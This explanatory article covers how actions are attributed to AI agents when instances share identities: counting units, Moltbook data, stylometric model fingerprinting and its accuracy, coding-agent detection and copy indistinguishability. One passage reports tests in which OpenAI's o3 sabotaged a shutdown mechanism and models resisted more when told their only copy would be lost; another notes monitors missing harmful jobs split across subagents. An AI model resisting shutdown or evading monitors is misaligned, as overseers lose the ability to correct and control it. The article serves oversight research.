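# Attributing actions to individual AI agents when many instances share one identity

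## What counts as one agent, and what different observers can see

Agent attribution means establishing which AI agent performed an action, how many agents took part, and who deployed them. An AI agent is a language model given a task and tools that let it post messages, write code or spend money with little supervision. Attribution is hard because many running copies of one model can act under a single name, several models can share a login, and one person can run hundreds of agents that appear unrelated. Platform moderators, AI companies, investigators and courts all have to sort such activity into separate actors, and they work from different evidence.

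The number of agents on Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, can vary widely depending on what counts as one agent. The site opened in late January 2026 and works like Reddit, with agents posting, commenting and voting in communities called submolts. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent working on its owner's computer. People create the agents and then direct them to join, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026), which covered Meta's purchase of the site in March 2026.

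Within days of its launch, Moltbook was advertising 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz then discovered that they could read and edit the site's entire database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that it contained about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. Anyone could register agents in bulk with a simple script, and the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person posting through the same interface.

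Registrations are a poor measure of working agents, though. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted 184,909 agents that posted or commented between the launch and 6 October 2026, about 12% of the 1.5 million. The share falls below 7% if the total is instead the 2.8 million agents shown on a later version of the homepage, reproduced in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). The 17,000 owner records also need not mean 17,000 people. According to Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, a single request to the site registered an agent, with no login, and a human then verified it by email and with a post on X (formerly Twitter). One person can open several email and X accounts. Wiz's figure of 88 agents per owner is an average over every registration at the end of January, and a few owners with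 huge batches of idle accounts could produce it.

### The units

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "agent" itself, which people use for several different things. The following terms keep them apart.

- Model: a trained set of weights, such as one released version of Claude or GPT.
- Instance: one running use of a model with its own context, meaning the text the model is working from. Many instances can run from the same weights at once.
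- Session: the series of model calls that a vendor or tool records as one continuous piece of work.
- Agent: an instance, or a set of instances working together, with tools and a task.
- Subagent: an agent that another agent starts and directs to do part of its task. Engineers call the directing agent an orchestrator.
- Persona: the name, character and manner that a prompt gives to an agent.
- Account: the login, key or profile under which a system records actions.
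- Operator: the person or organisation that configures and deploys an agent.
- Principal: the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts.
- Vendor: the company that hosts the model and logs the calls made to it.

None of these corresponds one to one with another. Suppose a contractor runs agents for two clients, a ferry company and a hotel. The ferry company's agent has a Moltbook profile and an email login. Its orchestrator is a Claude instance with a harbour-guide persona, and it starts two subagents with a fact-checker persona, one running on Claude and the other on Qwen, an open model that the contractor runs on a private server. At midnight the orchestrator crashes, and the contractor's software starts a new instance that reads the old one's notes and continues its work. The hotel has one Moltbook profile, used by a single Claude instance with the same harbour-guide persona.

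That arrangement has one operator, two principals, two models, two personas, three accounts and five instances. Claude's vendor records three sessions, because it logs the first orchestrator and its Claude subagent together and never sees the Qwen subagent. The arrangement has two agents if you count working systems and five if you count instances.

Which of those answers is right depends on why one is counting. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models how a population of AI systems might grow by taking over computing power or recruiting other systems. It therefore counts a controller and its internal subagents as one unit when they act as one system, and it does not count machines, processes or model calls. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) is concerned with how much AI mental activity there may be in future, and it describes individuals as awkward to count when people can clone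 a system, fork it or move it between machines. One alternative it considers is to total the computation, which avoids the question of identity. That total doesn't help an investigator, who needs to identify which agent took an action.

Philosophers ask a version of the same question when they ask what a chatbot user is talking to. David Chalmers answers that it is a virtual entity bound to a "conversation-based memory thread". The quotation comes from his abstract for the Simons Foundation seminar *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, which shares its title with a November 2025 paper. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that Chalmers reaches this answer by holding that the interlocutor should really process the inputs and outputs it seems to process, persist through a conversation, hold coherent apparent beliefs and desires, have the beliefs and desires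 it appears to have, and form a single unified system.

The model does badly on that test because it is an abstract object that stays the same while conversations change, and it behaves very differently from one context to the next. Hardware does no better, since a service may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once. A "virtual instance", which is the model as it runs on one conversation regardless of hardware, comes closer, and it is roughly what "instance" means in the list above. But some services switch models partway through a conversation, and Chalmers wants the interlocutor to survive the switch, so he turns to the thread. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes a definition of a thread as a series of instances in which each receives the previous one's conversational history as its own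 context.

Congdon accepts the thread as a description of the interlocutor but doubts that it refers to anything substantial. He suggests that alternating two models word by word would probably still produce coherent text, though he has not tried it. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance. When a model predicts its next word, it uses stored results from its processing of every earlier word, and these contain far more information than the transcript. In Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized open model, the prediction at the 101st token (a word or piece of a word) uses 64,000 separate links to earlier positions. Beckmann and Butlin think personas should also be candidates, and they allow that there may be no single correct solution.

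The thread is practical for attribution because it is close to what a conversation log contains, but it fits teamwork poorly. In the ferry example, a subagent that starts with an empty context is a new thread even though it is working on a task for the orchestrator. A replacement orchestrator that has only its predecessor's notes is also a new thread. If someone copies a conversation into two instances, both succeed the original and the thread forks. Chalmers was trying to identify a conversational partner, and a team that divides up a job may contain many.

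### Thin and thick identity

Lawyers start with a harm and look for someone who is responsible for it. *How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, opens with a fictional story set in 2030, with invented model versions. A man taps "Yes" when his Claude app offers to speed up his home internet. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself. Some consult a network service built on GPT-7, a group of small Qwen agents probes the router and nearby access points, and the household's Alexa coordinates with them. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door because the home network has been running through other people's access points, including a defence contractor's. The Qwen agents no longer exist. One step is recorded as approved by "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", which nobody admits to running.

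Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity from thick identity. Thin identity ties an AI's action to a human principal, much as banking rules tie a payment to a known customer. Thick identity separates one AI agent from another, and they define an agent as a cluster of instances that pursues a stable and coherent set of goals. Thin identity still requires some sorting of agents, since otherwise one agent's act may be attributed to another agent's principal. When Meta bought Moltbook, one of its executives praised a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners", according to Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook*. Tying agents to owners in this way provides thin identity but doesn't establish how many agents an owner has.

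Scholars disagree about whether the law also needs thick identity. The legal scholar Jack Balkin, whom Arbel and colleagues quote, holds that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among humans when machines cause harm. If he is right, thin identity is enough. Arbel and colleagues reply that a careful owner often cannot foresee what an agent will do, just as an employer cannot foresee every crime by an employee, and that the law punishes the employee too. They propose a new kind of corporation that humans own and AIs run. Their argument holds only if AI agents change course when they face penalties and outsiders can identify the agents' goals. They defend the first condition at length, based on how agents already adapt to costs and obstacles. They concede that identifying goals is difficult, and give six reasons why.

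Agents are hard to count, most plainly in swarms. When seventeen copies work on one job, there is no obvious line between one bundle of beliefs and desires and the next. Different models, such as Claude, GPT-7 and Qwen, may also act together more closely than two Claudes on unrelated tasks. An agent may gradually receive new weights, a revised system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and fresh context until nothing of the original is left, and no particular change marks the end of the old agent. Because instances can be created and deleted rapidly, some last minutes and others years, and a rule that suits one kind may not suit the other. When an agent is copied, someone must decide whether the copy includes only the weights, the system prompt too, or the whole conversation so far, and then which of the results is the original. Nobody can yet read an agent's goals reliably from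 its weights, so observers infer them from behaviour, and two instances can behave alike while pursuing different ends.

A log of every time an instance was started, copied or deleted would show which instances existed and where each came from. But an observer could know all the facts and still have to decide whether a swarm counts as one agent, or when a much-altered agent has become a new one.

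Experiments help only a little with that choice. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI agents, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Several models resisted more when told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend concern for themselves to their copies. But the prompt also made the shutdown sound permanent, which alone might explain the difference.

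### Four questions and two kinds of error

An observer who wants to attribute actions may be asking any of four things:

1. How many agents are there?
2. Do two actions share an agent?
3. Which agent did a given act?
4. Whose agent was it?

Answering one of these questions often leaves the others open. If a false sailing time appears on the ferry company's profile, an observer who knows the contractor's name knows whose agent posted it, but not whether the orchestrator invented the time or a fact-checker supplied it. An observer might also show that two posts came from the same agent without knowing who runs it. Identifying which agent did something also requires a list of candidates, and on an open platform that list may not include the true author.

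Counting agents by comparing actions in pairs and grouping the matches can give a useless count, even when the test works well on a single pair. A thousand posts make 499,500 pairs. If every post came from a different agent and the test wrongly matched 1% of pairs, it would produce about 5,000 false links, each of which can join two whole groups. The matches may also contradict one another, with post A matching B and B matching C while A and C appear to be by different agents.

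Attribution can go wrong by treating two agents as one, a false merge, or by treating one agent as two, a false split. Arbel and colleagues illustrate both errors with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either behaves badly, Anna gets the blame. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, this is a false merge, and Betty has no reason to stop. If instead each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, they are one agent for the law's purposes. Treating them as two is then a false split, which makes the law easier to evade because Anna can confess to everything and give her property to Betty, who carries on.

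False merges can harm people who weren't involved. A platform that suspends every account with the harbour-guide persona because of the ferry company's post also silences the hotel. An investigator who merges two operators' agents may accuse the wrong person. False splits hide connections. Coordinated accounts, such as some on Moltbook, can pass for independent voices, and suspending one leaves the rest active. Inside a company, a monitor that checks each subagent separately may miss a harmful job that an orchestrator has divided into innocent-looking pieces. Someone deciding on punishment will usually worry more about false merges, whereas false splits are usually the bigger concern when trying to stop an attack in progress.

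### Who can see what

How well anyone can answer the four questions depends on the records within reach. The table sets out the usual position of four observers.

| Observer | Evidence it holds | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Public posts, their times, profile names and any linked social media handles | The models, instances and human instructions behind a profile |
| Platform | Registration records, access keys, owners' contact details, private messages | Which model wrote a post, and what happens on the owner's computer |
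| Vendor | Prompts, outputs and session records for its own models, and the customer behind each key | Calls to other vendors' models, and open models on private machines |
| Operator | Configuration and memory files, the instructions it gave, logs from its own software | Other operators' agents, and any step its software did not log |

Bystanders have studied Moltbook most, but they can establish little from public data about who controls an agent. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) collected 61 days of activity from 175,036 agents. Moltbook did not verify whether an agent acted alone, acted under human direction or was a human posing as an agent, so the paper could not establish this for any given agent. Two other studies, covering nearly the same fortnight, estimated how many agents humans influenced. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) used posting patterns and profile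 disclosures to estimate that 15–20% of active posters had some human steering. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, looked at how regularly agents posted and classed 54.8% as human-influenced. Li's method needs at least five posts from an agent, which left 9,838 of the 55,932 agents in the data, and almost a third of those were ambiguous.

Moltbook itself held much more information. Wiz found a table of agents with their access keys and verification codes, and a table of owners with their email addresses and X handles. A platform can use such records to identify an account's owner, if the owner gave true details. The records are weaker evidence of who acted. While the database was open, anyone could take an agent's key and post in its name, and Wiz's researchers confirmed that a stranger could rewrite existing posts. An account record from that period therefore shows little beyond which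 key someone used.

An agent's operator holds the files that best explain its conduct. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes three on OpenClaw: SOUL.md sets the agent's beliefs and personality, HEARTBEAT.md its routine, and MEMORY.md what it carries from one session to the next. Someone who could read these files and the software's logs could often tell whether two profiles share a persona or whether a human ordered a particular post. Operators have reason to keep these records private. Arbel and colleagues point out that even people who have done nothing malicious will prefer their agents' actions to be hard to trace, because tracing exposes them to liability.

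Ordinary logs are poorly suited to attributing actions to individual agents because they assume an identifiable human behind each online action, according to *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025), the Institute for Security and Technology's account of a closed workshop in Washington. Participants warned of a "traceability crisis" as agents pass work to one another across tools and organisations. In the router story, Anthropic could search its own records for the mysterious build of Claude, but it would find nothing if the name was false or the agent was really a Qwen model on somebody's private machine.

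## Working out which model wrote a text

Authorship attribution means deciding which of several candidates wrote a text. Researchers have applied it to human writers since the nineteenth century and now apply it to language models. An investigator collects texts known to come from each candidate and converts them into numerical features. A program called a classifier then learns which features go with which candidate. The investigator also needs a rule for texts that resemble no candidate's writing.

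The features can be simple. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, used four kinds:

- Layout: the length of a response, its headings and lists, its punctuation and how often it repeats itself.
- Grammar and vocabulary: how varied the words are, how often function words such as "the" and "of" appear, and which parts of speech follow one another.
- Sequences: single words, pairs of words, and runs of three to five characters, which capture favourite phrases and spellings.
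- Embeddings: lists of numbers, computed by another AI model, that represent what a passage means.

When testing their classifier, they put all the answers to each prompt in either the training texts or the test texts. Otherwise the classifier might have done well by recognising topics.

An ordinary classifier always picks one of its candidates, even when the true author isn't among them. The usual remedy is to set a confidence threshold below which the classifier returns "none of these". Raising the threshold reduces false matches but also rejects more correct ones.

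Authorship verification tests whether two texts have the same author by measuring how similar they are and comparing the result with a cut-off. It needs no list of candidates, which makes it useful on open platforms. But if the verifier has learned to recognise models, a match shows only that the same model probably wrote both texts, and two unrelated agents may use that model.

### Why models have fingerprints

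A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one. Training sets those probabilities, so models with different training favour slightly different words, openings and layouts. A preference too weak to notice in one sentence can become measurable over a few hundred words. Such a preference is a model fingerprint. *AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes it from a watermark, which someone embeds on purpose.

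Some fingerprints are easy to see. Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, reported that GPT-5.2 kept using the phrase "not verifiable as stated" when analysing political claims. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, asked the open model Gemma-3-27B for a random digit in new conversations, and 94% of its answers were 3. Requests for random numbers expose such habits well because no answer is more correct than another.

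It is harder to work out which model wrote a text when the task left the model little choice. Modarres and colleagues' classifier chose among eight models, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. It identified the model for 95% of texts that gave arguments or advice, but for only 36% of texts in which the model had rewritten a supplied passage. An agent that summarises documents or fills in forms will therefore be harder to identify than one that writes essays.

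Related models can also be harder to tell apart. In a two-way choice between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, the classifier was right 61% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But related models don't always write alike. Developers often train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", and the classifier told one Mistral teacher from its student in 99.6% of cases.

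### Accuracy under changed conditions

Two studies from October 2026 show how much accuracy depends on what changes between training and use. Modarres and colleagues collected answers to 799 open-ended English prompts from eight models, one from each of the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek, Claude, Gemini and GPT families. They then removed or rewrote parts of the answers.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested attribution across five model families in *Who's Behind the Text?*, using texts of 90 to 220 words. They adapted a small language model to each family's writing, then attributed a disputed text to the family whose adapted model gave it the highest probability, limiting the influence of any single word. They trained on text from the oldest of four versions in each family and tested on text from the later three.

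| Study | Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Modarres and colleagues (guessing: 12.5%) | Unaltered answers | 81% |
| | Formatting, punctuation, capitals and the opening and closing words removed | 67% |
| | Another model paraphrased the whole answer | 72% |
| | Paraphrased, then stripped in the same way | 56% |
| | Prompts from a new source | 68–84% |
| | Trained on English, tested on Persian or Chinese | 35% or 39% |
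| Ko and colleagues (guessing: 20%) | Familiar subjects and model versions | 99.7% |
| | New subjects, with a persona in the prompt | 98% |
| | Newer model versions | 84% |
| | New subjects and newer versions | 74% |

Much of the difference between 81% and 99.7% on familiar material is probably due to training data. Ko and colleagues had about 30,000 texts per family, whereas Modarres and colleagues had fewer than 800 per model and had to choose among more models. An investigator with a few dozen posts should expect accuracy closer to 81%, or lower. Short posts are also harder to attribute. Modarres and colleagues' accuracy fell to between 22% and 27% with only 50 words of paraphrased and stripped text.

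Ko and colleagues' results also suggest that attribution goes out of date. Their method's performance fell by less than two percentage points on a new subject, but by 15 on newer model versions. Vendors release new versions every few months, so a classifier needs fresh samples to stay accurate.

Changing the language reduces accuracy more. *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts* (La Cava, Macko and colleagues, 2025) tested attribution on news articles in 18 languages, written by people and seven older models. The best methods reached a macro F1 of 0.93 when the training texts covered every language, but did poorly on language families and scripts missing from the training texts. F1 combines the share of a classifier's attributions to a model that are correct with the share of that model's texts it finds. Macro F1 averages this over all the candidates equally, and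 a perfect score is 1.

Dietrich's June 2026 study reached an even higher score, a macro F1 of 0.978, on a narrow task. Four commercial models (Claude, GPT, Gemini and Mistral) analysed 55 political statements under identical instructions, with their names hidden. Dietrich trained a small classifier on these analyses, then tested it on analyses of 24 new statements. Each model analysed each new statement five times, so the test included hundreds of texts but only 24 topics.

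The experiment addressed a worry that models judging one another's work may favour their peers. Hiding the authors' names was meant to prevent this, but the result shows that the text can still reveal which model wrote it. Without a special classifier, Claude named the right family 70% of the time with no examples and 99.6% after seeing 40 labelled ones. But the test changed only the statements and kept the instructions and the four commercial models the same, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would work on an agent whose owner has given it a different persona.

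### Models the classifier has never seen

Dietrich's classifier could also label a text "unknown", and did so accurately for texts from Qwen and Llama. However, its training data included texts labelled "unknown", so this is weak evidence that it would give that label to texts from a new model.

*Who Wrote the Book?* (Shetty, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this more strictly. The researchers had ten models write books averaging 49,000 words and trained several classifiers, each with a confidence threshold. With plenty of training books, four established methods scored about 0.95 on books by models included in their training. The researchers then left one model out of training and tested the classifiers on its books, where the correct answer was to reject every candidate. Even with whole books to classify, all four methods scored below 0.5, and the best method scored 0.58. That method, which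 the researchers developed, uses a small language model to measure how predictable each word is and records how predictability changes from one word to the next.

Attribution methods can also mistake an unfamiliar model for a familiar one. Ko and colleagues trained their method only on GPT, Claude and Gemini, then tested it on texts from other vendors' models. It attributed 94% of the texts from MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo and 85% of those from Kimi-K2.6 to Claude, and 91% of those from DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT. The method could answer "none" when no family explained a text better than the unadapted model did, but it gave that answer for at most 0.4% of the texts from any of these models.

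One possible reason is that developers trained these models partly on Claude's or GPT's output. The method identified the correct teacher for six student models whose teachers are public, but a resemblance alone doesn't prove that a model had a particular teacher. Even when the method confidently matches a text to Claude, another model that writes like Claude may have written it.

### Coding agents

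Software projects provide a large natural test. Programmers save their work in commits, each with a short message, and propose changes through pull requests, which have a title and description. Many people run a coding agent on their own computer and submit the result under their own account.

The simplest check is to look for a signature. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) searched the author and co-author fields of commits for "claude", "cursor" and "copilot". It found 48,563 agent commits. The researchers inspected 500 of them, and all had been identified correctly. This kind of search misses commits where the agent left no name or a user deleted it.

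Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, trained a classifier to recognise the habits of five products in 33,580 pull requests from OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. It used 41 features, such as message length and the number of files changed, and reached an F1 score of 97.2%. Codex raised the average because it supplied 65% of the pull requests and was easy to recognise. The classifier correctly identified only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests.

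Signatures may also have made the agents easier to identify. The dataset identified Claude Code's work by the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude", and such lines make short messages look long. A follow-up, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), removed names, links and signature lines before measuring anything, and macro F1 was then 0.84. In a test on text alone, the score for Claude Code was 0.72 with its signatures and 0.45 without them. *AgenTag* also found that Codex's commit messages were unusually brief, correcting the earlier study, which had associated Codex with long, multi-line ones.

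Most of the evidence came from descriptions and commit messages. Together they scored 0.89 on a balanced sample, while the code alone scored 0.59. Studies of human programmers usually find that code is more distinctive. The text-based classifier's macro F1 fell from about 0.81 to 0.74 on unfamiliar projects, and to 0.75 on pull requests newer than its training data. When Ghaleb compared a pull request from an unfamiliar product with one from a familiar product, the method ranked the unfamiliar one as more unusual about 84% of the time. Ghaleb recommends using that result to choose cases for review because it is too unreliable to settle authorship.

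This kind of match identifies a product, but some products let users choose among several models. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the model itself from how an agent works. They set coding tasks that revealed whether the agent checked its edits, how it recovered from a temporary failure, and what it did when the instructions contradicted the tests. Their method picked the correct model out of 24 between 91% and 99% of the time. When the test included models the method had no records of, balanced accuracy, which gives known and unknown models equal weight, was about 80%.

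Wang and colleagues had to collect separate reference data for each harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes traces left by the harness itself, such as how it masks passwords before the model reads them, whether it runs several tool calls at once, and how it identifies itself to websites. Moving an agent to a new harness can therefore change its behaviour even if the model stays the same.

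### Several models behind one account

An account's output may come from more than one model. A router sends each request to whichever model is cheapest or best suited to it, and an ensemble combines the work of several. The operator may not know which models are involved, so the operator's settings are imperfect evidence of which one wrote a text. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers that did not match the published weights. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines unofficial resellers, known as shadow APIs, that may not supply the model they advertise.

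Anyone who can query such a service can estimate what share of its requests each model handles. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, do this by repeatedly asking for random numbers or strings. They first find answers that the advertised model rarely gives and a possible substitute gives more often. If the advertised model gives these answers at rate *a*, the substitute at rate *q* and the service at rate *f*, the substitute's share of the requests is (*f* − *a*) / (*q* − *a*).

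Suppose the rates are 5% for the advertised model, 65% for the substitute and 23% for the service. The substitute's share is (23 − 5)/(65 − 5), or 30%. If nobody has a sample of the substitute, its rate is unknown, but the tester can assume the highest possible rate, 100%, to get a minimum share of (23 − 5)/(100 − 5), or about 19%.

When a substitute model had a 30% share, the method detected it 85% of the time on average among pairs of commercial models different enough to test. It raised false alarms in 1.7% of tests. When it had samples of the substitute, it estimated the share to within four percentage points.

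Someone who can only read an account's posts must rely on a classifier and allow for its mistakes. If Claude wrote all of an account's 1,000 posts and the classifier is right 98% of the time, it will attribute about 20 of them to other models. The results are evidence of a second model only if the share of posts attributed to that model is clearly above the classifier's error rate on similar posts.

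Even two genuine fingerprints show only that at least two models took part. The ferry company's Claude orchestrator directs one Claude subagent and one Qwen subagent. The posts from these three instances could carry two fingerprints, and that number would stay the same if the contractor started fifty more Claude subagents. A single agent behind a router could also produce both fingerprints. The ferry company's orchestrator and the hotel's agent share one fingerprint, even though they work for different clients. Telling them apart would require differences between copies of the same model, which are much harder to find.

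### When an agent changes model

Agents also change models in the middle of a task for ordinary reasons. A vendor may retire a version, a service may be overloaded, or the operator may want to save money. The new model receives the conversation so far and continues the task.

Suppose the ferry company's orchestrator runs on Claude until noon and on GPT afterwards. An observer who treats each fingerprint as a separate agent will conclude that one agent left and another took over the account. There were two instances, but the task, notes, tools and operator stayed the same, so an observer who is counting working systems has wrongly counted one as two. The pattern over time helps only a little in telling these cases apart. A single change at noon could be a switch of model or a handover between two agents, and frequent alternation could come from a router or from two agents taking turns.

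A switch between models partway through a conversation may not be visible, because a model tends to imitate the conversation it takes over. Tian had one model write the first four replies in a conversation and another write the rest. When DeepSeek wrote its own conversations, a classifier recognised 97% of the time that the text was not Claude Sonnet's. When DeepSeek took over from Sonnet, the figure fell to 72%. For Claude Haiku, a smaller model from the same vendor as Sonnet, it fell from 87% to 54%. When Tian rewrote the earlier replies in a third model's style, the new model's writing moved towards that style, which suggests that it was copying the earlier replies.

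Long conversations can also make one model look like two. Tian asked models for random numbers late in a conversation and compared the answers with those from new conversations. The test wrongly detected a different model in 28% of long conversations with Sonnet and in all of those with Gemma. Gemma's most common digit had changed from 3 to 7.

Tian's solution is to send the claimed model the same conversation history four times for each reply under test, and check whether that reply stands out from the four new ones. Over four replies, this detected 81% of substitutes and wrongly flagged 5.6% of genuine sessions, at a cost of about $0.45 per session for Sonnet. The tester needs the full conversation, the settings used for the original replies, and access to the claimed model. An operator may have all of these, but someone reading the ferry company's posts won't have the conversation behind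 them.

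## Telling apart copies of the same model

Nobody can tell two instances of one model apart by their text if they have the same context and sampling settings. The weights and the context together determine the probability of every possible next word, and the sampling settings determine how the software picks one. When all of these match, each instance has the same chance of producing any given text. Their outputs will usually differ because the picking is random, but those differences don't reveal which instance wrote which text.

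A test of authorship takes the ratio of a text's probability under one candidate to its probability under the other. For two matching instances, that ratio is 1 for every text, so the text gives no evidence about which one wrote it. If the two were equally likely to be the author beforehand, any rule for choosing between them will be right half the time, however much stylometry or machine learning improves.

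Two copies don't match exactly for long, though. Once they have written different first posts and kept them in context, their contexts differ, and one may refer to something only it wrote. Differences in system prompt, memory files, task or tools also change the context, and therefore the output probabilities. Rounding differences between chips can shift these probabilities very slightly too, but they come from the hardware rather than from either instance.

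Suppose the ferry company's contractor starts fifty Claude subagents with the same fact-checker prompt and asks each to check the same timetable. Their replies contain no evidence of which subagent wrote which. If each subagent gets a different page, anyone who knows the assignments can easily match the replies to the subagents by subject, but the style of the replies still doesn't help.

### How much text a small difference requires

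Most copies in real use differ at least a little. The amount of text an observer needs to tell them apart depends on the size of the difference, which statisticians measure as a divergence. Suppose an investigator has the system prompts of two instances, A and B, and can run the model. The investigator feeds it a text that A wrote, first under A's prompt and then under B's, and records the probability of each token both times. A token's score is the natural logarithm of its probability under A's prompt minus the natural logarithm of its probability under B's. The average score over A's writing is the divergence, *D*, measured in nats.

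Each token adds about *D* of evidence, so *n* tokens give about *nD*. By Stein's lemma, the chance that the best test attributes B's text to A shrinks roughly as e^(−*nD*). The observer therefore needs about ln(1/β)/*D* tokens to reduce this error rate to β.

If *D* is 0.001, the right prompt makes each token about 0.1% more probable on average. Reaching an error rate of one in a thousand then takes ln(1000)/0.001, or about 6,900 tokens. The table shows how the number of tokens changes with *D*, assuming an English token is three-quarters of a word.

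| Divergence per token (nats) | Tokens needed for β = 0.001 | Approximate words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 690 | 520 |
| 0.001 | 6,900 | 5,200 |
| 0.0001 | 69,000 | 52,000 |
| 0 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

These figures understate how much text an observer would need. The formula leaves out the opposite mistake, rejecting text that A did write. Also limiting that error to 5% would raise the requirement at *D* = 0.001 to about 11,200 tokens. The formula also assumes that the observer knows both contexts exactly, whereas an outsider has to estimate each writer's habits from samples. Finally, it covers only two candidates. With 1,000 wrong candidates, keeping the total risk at one in a thousand requires limiting the risk for each to one in a million, which doubles the requirement from 6,900 tokens to about 13,800.

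### Why Moltbook accounts are easy to recognise

Agents on Moltbook are easier to identify from their writing than people on Reddit. In *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026) used data from 27 January to 9 February 2026 to compare five communities that exist on both sites, covering consciousness, philosophy, technology, trading and personal confessions. For each site, they trained a classifier to attribute texts to 50 authors based on the words each author favoured. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

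| What the classifier used | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Words, all texts | 89.6% | 45.8% |
| Words, 50 texts per author | 87.3% | 44.9% |
| Words, 25 texts per author | 82.3% | 37.3% |
| Words, 10 texts per author | 80.0% | 30.4% |
| Eight style features only | 48.6% | 14.7% |

The rows with equal numbers of texts matter because a few agents post a great deal, which gives a classifier more to learn from. The busiest agent wrote 4,219 posts and comments in the two weeks, while the busiest Reddit user wrote 216. Most of the gap remained when the numbers were equal. In a rerun in the paper's appendix, accuracy with ten texts each was 75.2% and 33.4%, a slightly smaller gap.

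This is consistent with the limit, because there is no reason to think the 50 accounts were copies of one another. Goyal and colleagues had no information about the model, prompt or human involvement behind any account. Some accounts probably ran on different models, which have their own fingerprints. Operators also write their own persona files, which can set an agent's interests as well as its voice. A classifier that counts words can detect those interests, so an agent that posts only about one trading strategy would be easy to recognise whatever its writing style.

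Limiting the classifier to eight style features removes most of that information. The features include average word and sentence length, variety of vocabulary, post length, and how often an author asks questions or hedges. Accuracy on Moltbook fell from 89.6% to 48.6% under this limit, which suggests that much of the original accuracy came from vocabulary and subject. Part of the fall is unavoidable, though, because eight averages carry less information than thousands of word counts.

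Even 48.6% is high for 50 candidates, and a few unusual accounts may explain much of it. In a plot of writing style, most Moltbook agents fell into one tight cluster and a few lay far outside it, while Reddit users spread out more evenly. An agent's posts also varied 36% less in length than a Reddit user's, as one would expect if the same prompt shaped every post. An agent with a consistent and unusual style is easy to pick out. Copies with similar prompts would sit close together, probably inside the cluster, where results could be poor even if the average across all 50 accounts is good.

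The hardest case on Moltbook is an owner who uses a script to register dozens of agents with the same model and persona file. The study doesn't show whether any of its 50 accounts were related in this way. Most agents also write too little for a subtle difference to show. Those in the study averaged about 15 texts of about 93 words each, or roughly 1,800 tokens. With that much text, even an ideal test would confuse two agents about one time in six if they differed by 0.001 nats per token.

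### Personas on one model

Changing only the persona while keeping the model fixed better shows how far a prompt can separate copies. In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) had models play customers contacting automated service agents. Each of eight personas, such as an anxious inquirer and a frustrated complainer, went through the same scenarios. One version of the prompts conveyed the persona in the usual way, with adjectives, a short description and some example phrases. The other set a level for each of eight habits, including hedging, politeness and writing in capitals, and told the model not to lapse into sounding like a helpful assistant.

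The researchers then compared every pair of conversations by their short runs of characters. Their score is the chance that two conversations by the same persona are more alike than two by different personas, so 0.5 means the personas are indistinguishable. With ordinary descriptions, the nine text-based models and settings scored between 0.40 and 0.57, averaging about 0.47. With specified habits, they scored between 0.41 and 0.67. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, and the Gemini models stayed below 0.5 with both kinds of prompt.

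A useless test should score 0.5, and the scores below that are probably due to the study's design. Each persona went through each scenario only once, so two conversations by the same persona always covered different scenarios, while some conversations by different personas shared a scenario and therefore many words. The scores may therefore understate weak differences between personas, but they still show that a label such as "busy multitasker" affects the text much less than the task does.

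Personas were also easier to separate when conversations were longer, with a correlation of 0.79 across the five service agents. Five agents is a small sample, but the sample-size formula predicts this pattern. Personas with conspicuous habits, such as the anxious inquirer, were the easiest to separate. The busy multitasker and the tech-savvy expert, whose prompts mostly told the model to leave habits out, were identified no better than chance.

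Encyclopedia articles gave a similar result. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models write about the same subjects in neutral, left-leaning and conservative personas, then compared how often each persona used 100 function words. The similarity between any two personas on the same model was between 0.96 and 0.98, where 1 means identical proportions. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that a persona leaves the model's fingerprint intact. However, some of the similarity comes from the language itself, because any two English texts use "the" and "of" heavily. The same comparison between different models would show how much.

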